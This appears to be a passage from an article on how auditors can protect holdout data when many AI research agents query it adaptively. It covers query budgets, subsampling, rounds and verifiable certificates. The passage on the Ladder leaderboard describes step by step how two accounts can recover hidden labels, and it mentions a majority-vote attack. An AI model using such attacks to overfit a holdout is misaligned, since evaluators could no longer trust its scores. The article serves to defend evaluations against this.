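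4. The holdout records stand out once k/n is larger than √k, which happens when k exceeds n².

The analyst then knows the holdout and can ask a question whose answer there is far from the population average.

The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most cryptographers believe they do. The records must also have more possible values than n items can cover, as photographs and text do. Steinke and Ullman prove the same n² limit for mechanisms with unlimited computing power, but then each record needs about n² bits, which is roughly 12 megabytes for 10,000 items.

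These results limit what an auditor can guarantee, but they don't mean that an ordinary audit will fail after n² queries, because research agents don't design the population or encrypt their questions. With 10,000 items, reaching n² would also take 100 million queries, or almost five years for 200 agents at AutoResearch's pace.

The same methods show that, if the data are complex enough, any mechanism needs at least about √k/α + 1/α² items, ignoring logarithmic factors. The November 2026 mechanism nearly reaches this minimum, so it can be improved only slightly without extra assumptions.

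An earlier proof that seemed to establish √k/α² as the minimum covers only mechanisms whose answers are accurate for both the holdout and the population, as Lyu and Talwar (2024) explain in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*. The new mechanism must therefore sometimes give answers that differ from the holdout score by more than α. An auditor who used it would have to defend those answers to a laboratory that wanted to see its raw score.

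The noise must also be unpredictable. Cohen and colleagues prove that an analyst with unlimited computing power can defeat any deterministic mechanism after about n log n queries. Against an analyst with limited computing power, a short random seed and a cryptographic generator are enough, so in practice the auditor mainly has to keep the seed secret. The theorem covers only mechanisms that estimate every score, so it doesn't rule out noiseless pass-or-fail audits.

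### Why connected agents share one budget

The 200-agent example counts all 10,000 queries together, although no agent asks more than 50. Like Thresholdout's privacy budget, the query count must cover all agents whenever the answers to one agent's queries can influence another agent's next query.

A shared memory connects agents directly. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests agents that keep the same session and workspace from task to task, so feedback from earlier tasks stays visible. If those tasks used the same holdout, giving each task a fresh budget would undercount the queries. Shin's forecasting loop handled restarts sensibly by letting each new session read the earlier results but instructing it to run no more than the experiments left in the original budget.

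Selection also connects agents, even if they never exchange messages, because the choice of which agent to copy depends on all their answers.

A shared model can carry the holdout's answers from one agent to another if the laboratory trains it on the agents' results, but not if its weights have stayed the same since before the auditor drew the holdout. Under the older private rate, truly isolated agents would need about a fourteenth of the data, because the requirement would grow with √50 instead of √10,000, apart from a correction for the number of agents. An auditor usually can't verify isolation, so one budget for the whole laboratory is safer.

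*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* shows that separate accounts can badly weaken a protected leaderboard. The Ladder tracks each account's best score, and the data it needs grows with M/α³, where M is the number of accounts a participant has and α is the error. At an error of one percentage point (α = 0.01), one account needs a million items and 200 accounts need 200 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With the theorem's constants included, 200 accounts need several billion items, more than using fresh data for every query would require.

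The Ladder always shows an account's first score, because there is no earlier one to beat. A participant who opens a new account for each submission therefore sees every score, as on an ordinary leaderboard, and can use the majority-vote attack.

An attacker with two accounts can recover all the hidden labels from a leaderboard that shows exact ranks, even without scores. The attacker submits random labels from one account, then flips one label and submits the new list from the other. The higher-ranked list has that label right. The attacker then flips another label in the better list and submits the result from the lower-ranked account, keeping the flip only if that account moves ahead. The attacker repeats this for every remaining label. An auditor who ranks competing agents could reveal the holdout labels in the same way.

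### Answering from random subsamples

Several results reduce the amount of data needed for protection in special circumstances. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2024) replaces added noise with the randomness of sampling. For each query about a model's accuracy, the auditor draws a random subsample of the holdout and reports the model's accuracy on it.

The amount of data needed still grows with the square root of the number of queries, k. The main benefit is less computation, because each answer uses only about n/√k of the n holdout items, or roughly 1% of them with 10,000 queries. The auditor can also stop early when a candidate is clearly failing, which suits agents whose ideas mostly fail.

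The method needs less data when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, since such scores vary less. For the same one-point error, a task with 98% model accuracy needs about a thirteenth as much data as one with 50%. Subsampling also works for answers that aren't numbers, such as which of eight candidates did best.

In return, the auditor has to accept answers that change if the same question is asked again. A laboratory might see the same program score 81.2% on Monday and 80.7% on Tuesday. Blanc's theorem also leaves out the constants, so it doesn't determine how large the holdout should be.

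### Counting rounds instead of queries

When agents submit two hundred questions together, none can depend on another's answer, so adaptivity increases only with the number of rounds. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that estimates the longest chain of dependent queries in an analysis program.

The choice of protection depends on the number of rounds. In one of their experiments, a program measured 400 variables and then asked one question based on all the results, which makes two rounds. Splitting the data gave the smallest error. In another, each of 400 questions depended on the earlier answers, and Gaussian noise reduced the error.

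In the 200-agent example, the auditor could collect one question from every agent, answer all 200 from a fresh sample and then start the next round. Fifty rounds of 64,500 items each take about 3.2 million items, a tenth of what the Gaussian mechanism needs. The agents could share everything between rounds. This is the most practical of these savings because it needs no new mathematics and the answers can be exact.

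The auditor would have to run the experiment in rounds on a common schedule, with fast agents waiting for slow ones. The tool is less helpful for research agents because a language model produces their next question, and software can't trace what that question depends on as it can for an ordinary program. The auditor would therefore have to enforce the rounds by holding back answers.

### Using a known distribution

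The n² limit applies to mechanisms that must work for every possible population. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) assumes that the auditor can sample from a known distribution close to the real one, meaning that no record is more than 1/λ times as likely in the real population as in the known one, for some fixed λ. The amount of data needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

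The mechanism builds a model of the holdout from past queries and uses it to answer new ones when it can. It corrects the model only when the model's answer is too far from the holdout score. The number of corrections is capped, so the agents' possible transcripts can still be counted, however many questions they ask.

A suitable case is a simulation in which a known program generates the inputs and only the correct labels are uncertain. An auditor would rarely have such a program for photographs or medical records. A large public dataset isn't enough, because the real population may contain records that the dataset lacks.

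Greater precision also requires much more data, because the requirement grows with 1/α⁴. At an error of one point, the proof's limit is 640,000 corrections in the simulation case, but the 200 agents ask only 10,000 questions, so the limit does not reduce the data needed. The method may help with millions of coarse questions, but not with a few thousand precise ones.

### Certificates

An auditor may need much less data to check an adaptive analysis than the laboratory needed to run it. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) have the laboratory publish its result and the answer to every query. If the analysis makes no random choices, the auditor reruns the program with those answers to reproduce the full list of queries, then tests the whole list on separate data.

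The list existed before the auditor's data had any influence on it, so the non-adaptive rate applies and the auditor needs only about log k/α² items, while the laboratory needs about √k/α². In the 200-agent example, 64,500 items would let the auditor measure all 10,000 quantities to within one point. The certificate would take up only about 8 kilobytes.

The auditor's data can also come from a different population than the laboratory's. If the certificate passes, the result is valid for the auditor's population, whatever data the laboratory used. In a case like Smith's DNA experiment, an auditor with a modest number of real genomes could reject a certificate whose answers held only for synthetic genomes.

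The auditor has to accept three conditions. The test data must stay out of the laboratory's reach until it publishes the certificate. The laboratory must disclose every answer. The auditor must also replay the analysis, which saves data but little computing.

Replaying is especially difficult for research agents because a language model's output is usually partly random. Ngo and Kim can handle a few rounds of randomness by using a hash to derive the random numbers from the certificate, so that a laboratory can't pick favorable ones. Their result would not cover an agent that makes new random choices throughout a long run. For such an agent, the laboratory would probably have to fix all the seeds at the start and make the model's output exactly repeatable.

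A certificate is worthwhile only if the intermediate answers matter. If the auditor only wants to check one final claim from each of the 200 agents, about 45,000 new items are enough for an error of one point, provided the agents freeze their claims first. Once the agents learn the results, the auditor has to replace those items before the next test or start counting the answers.
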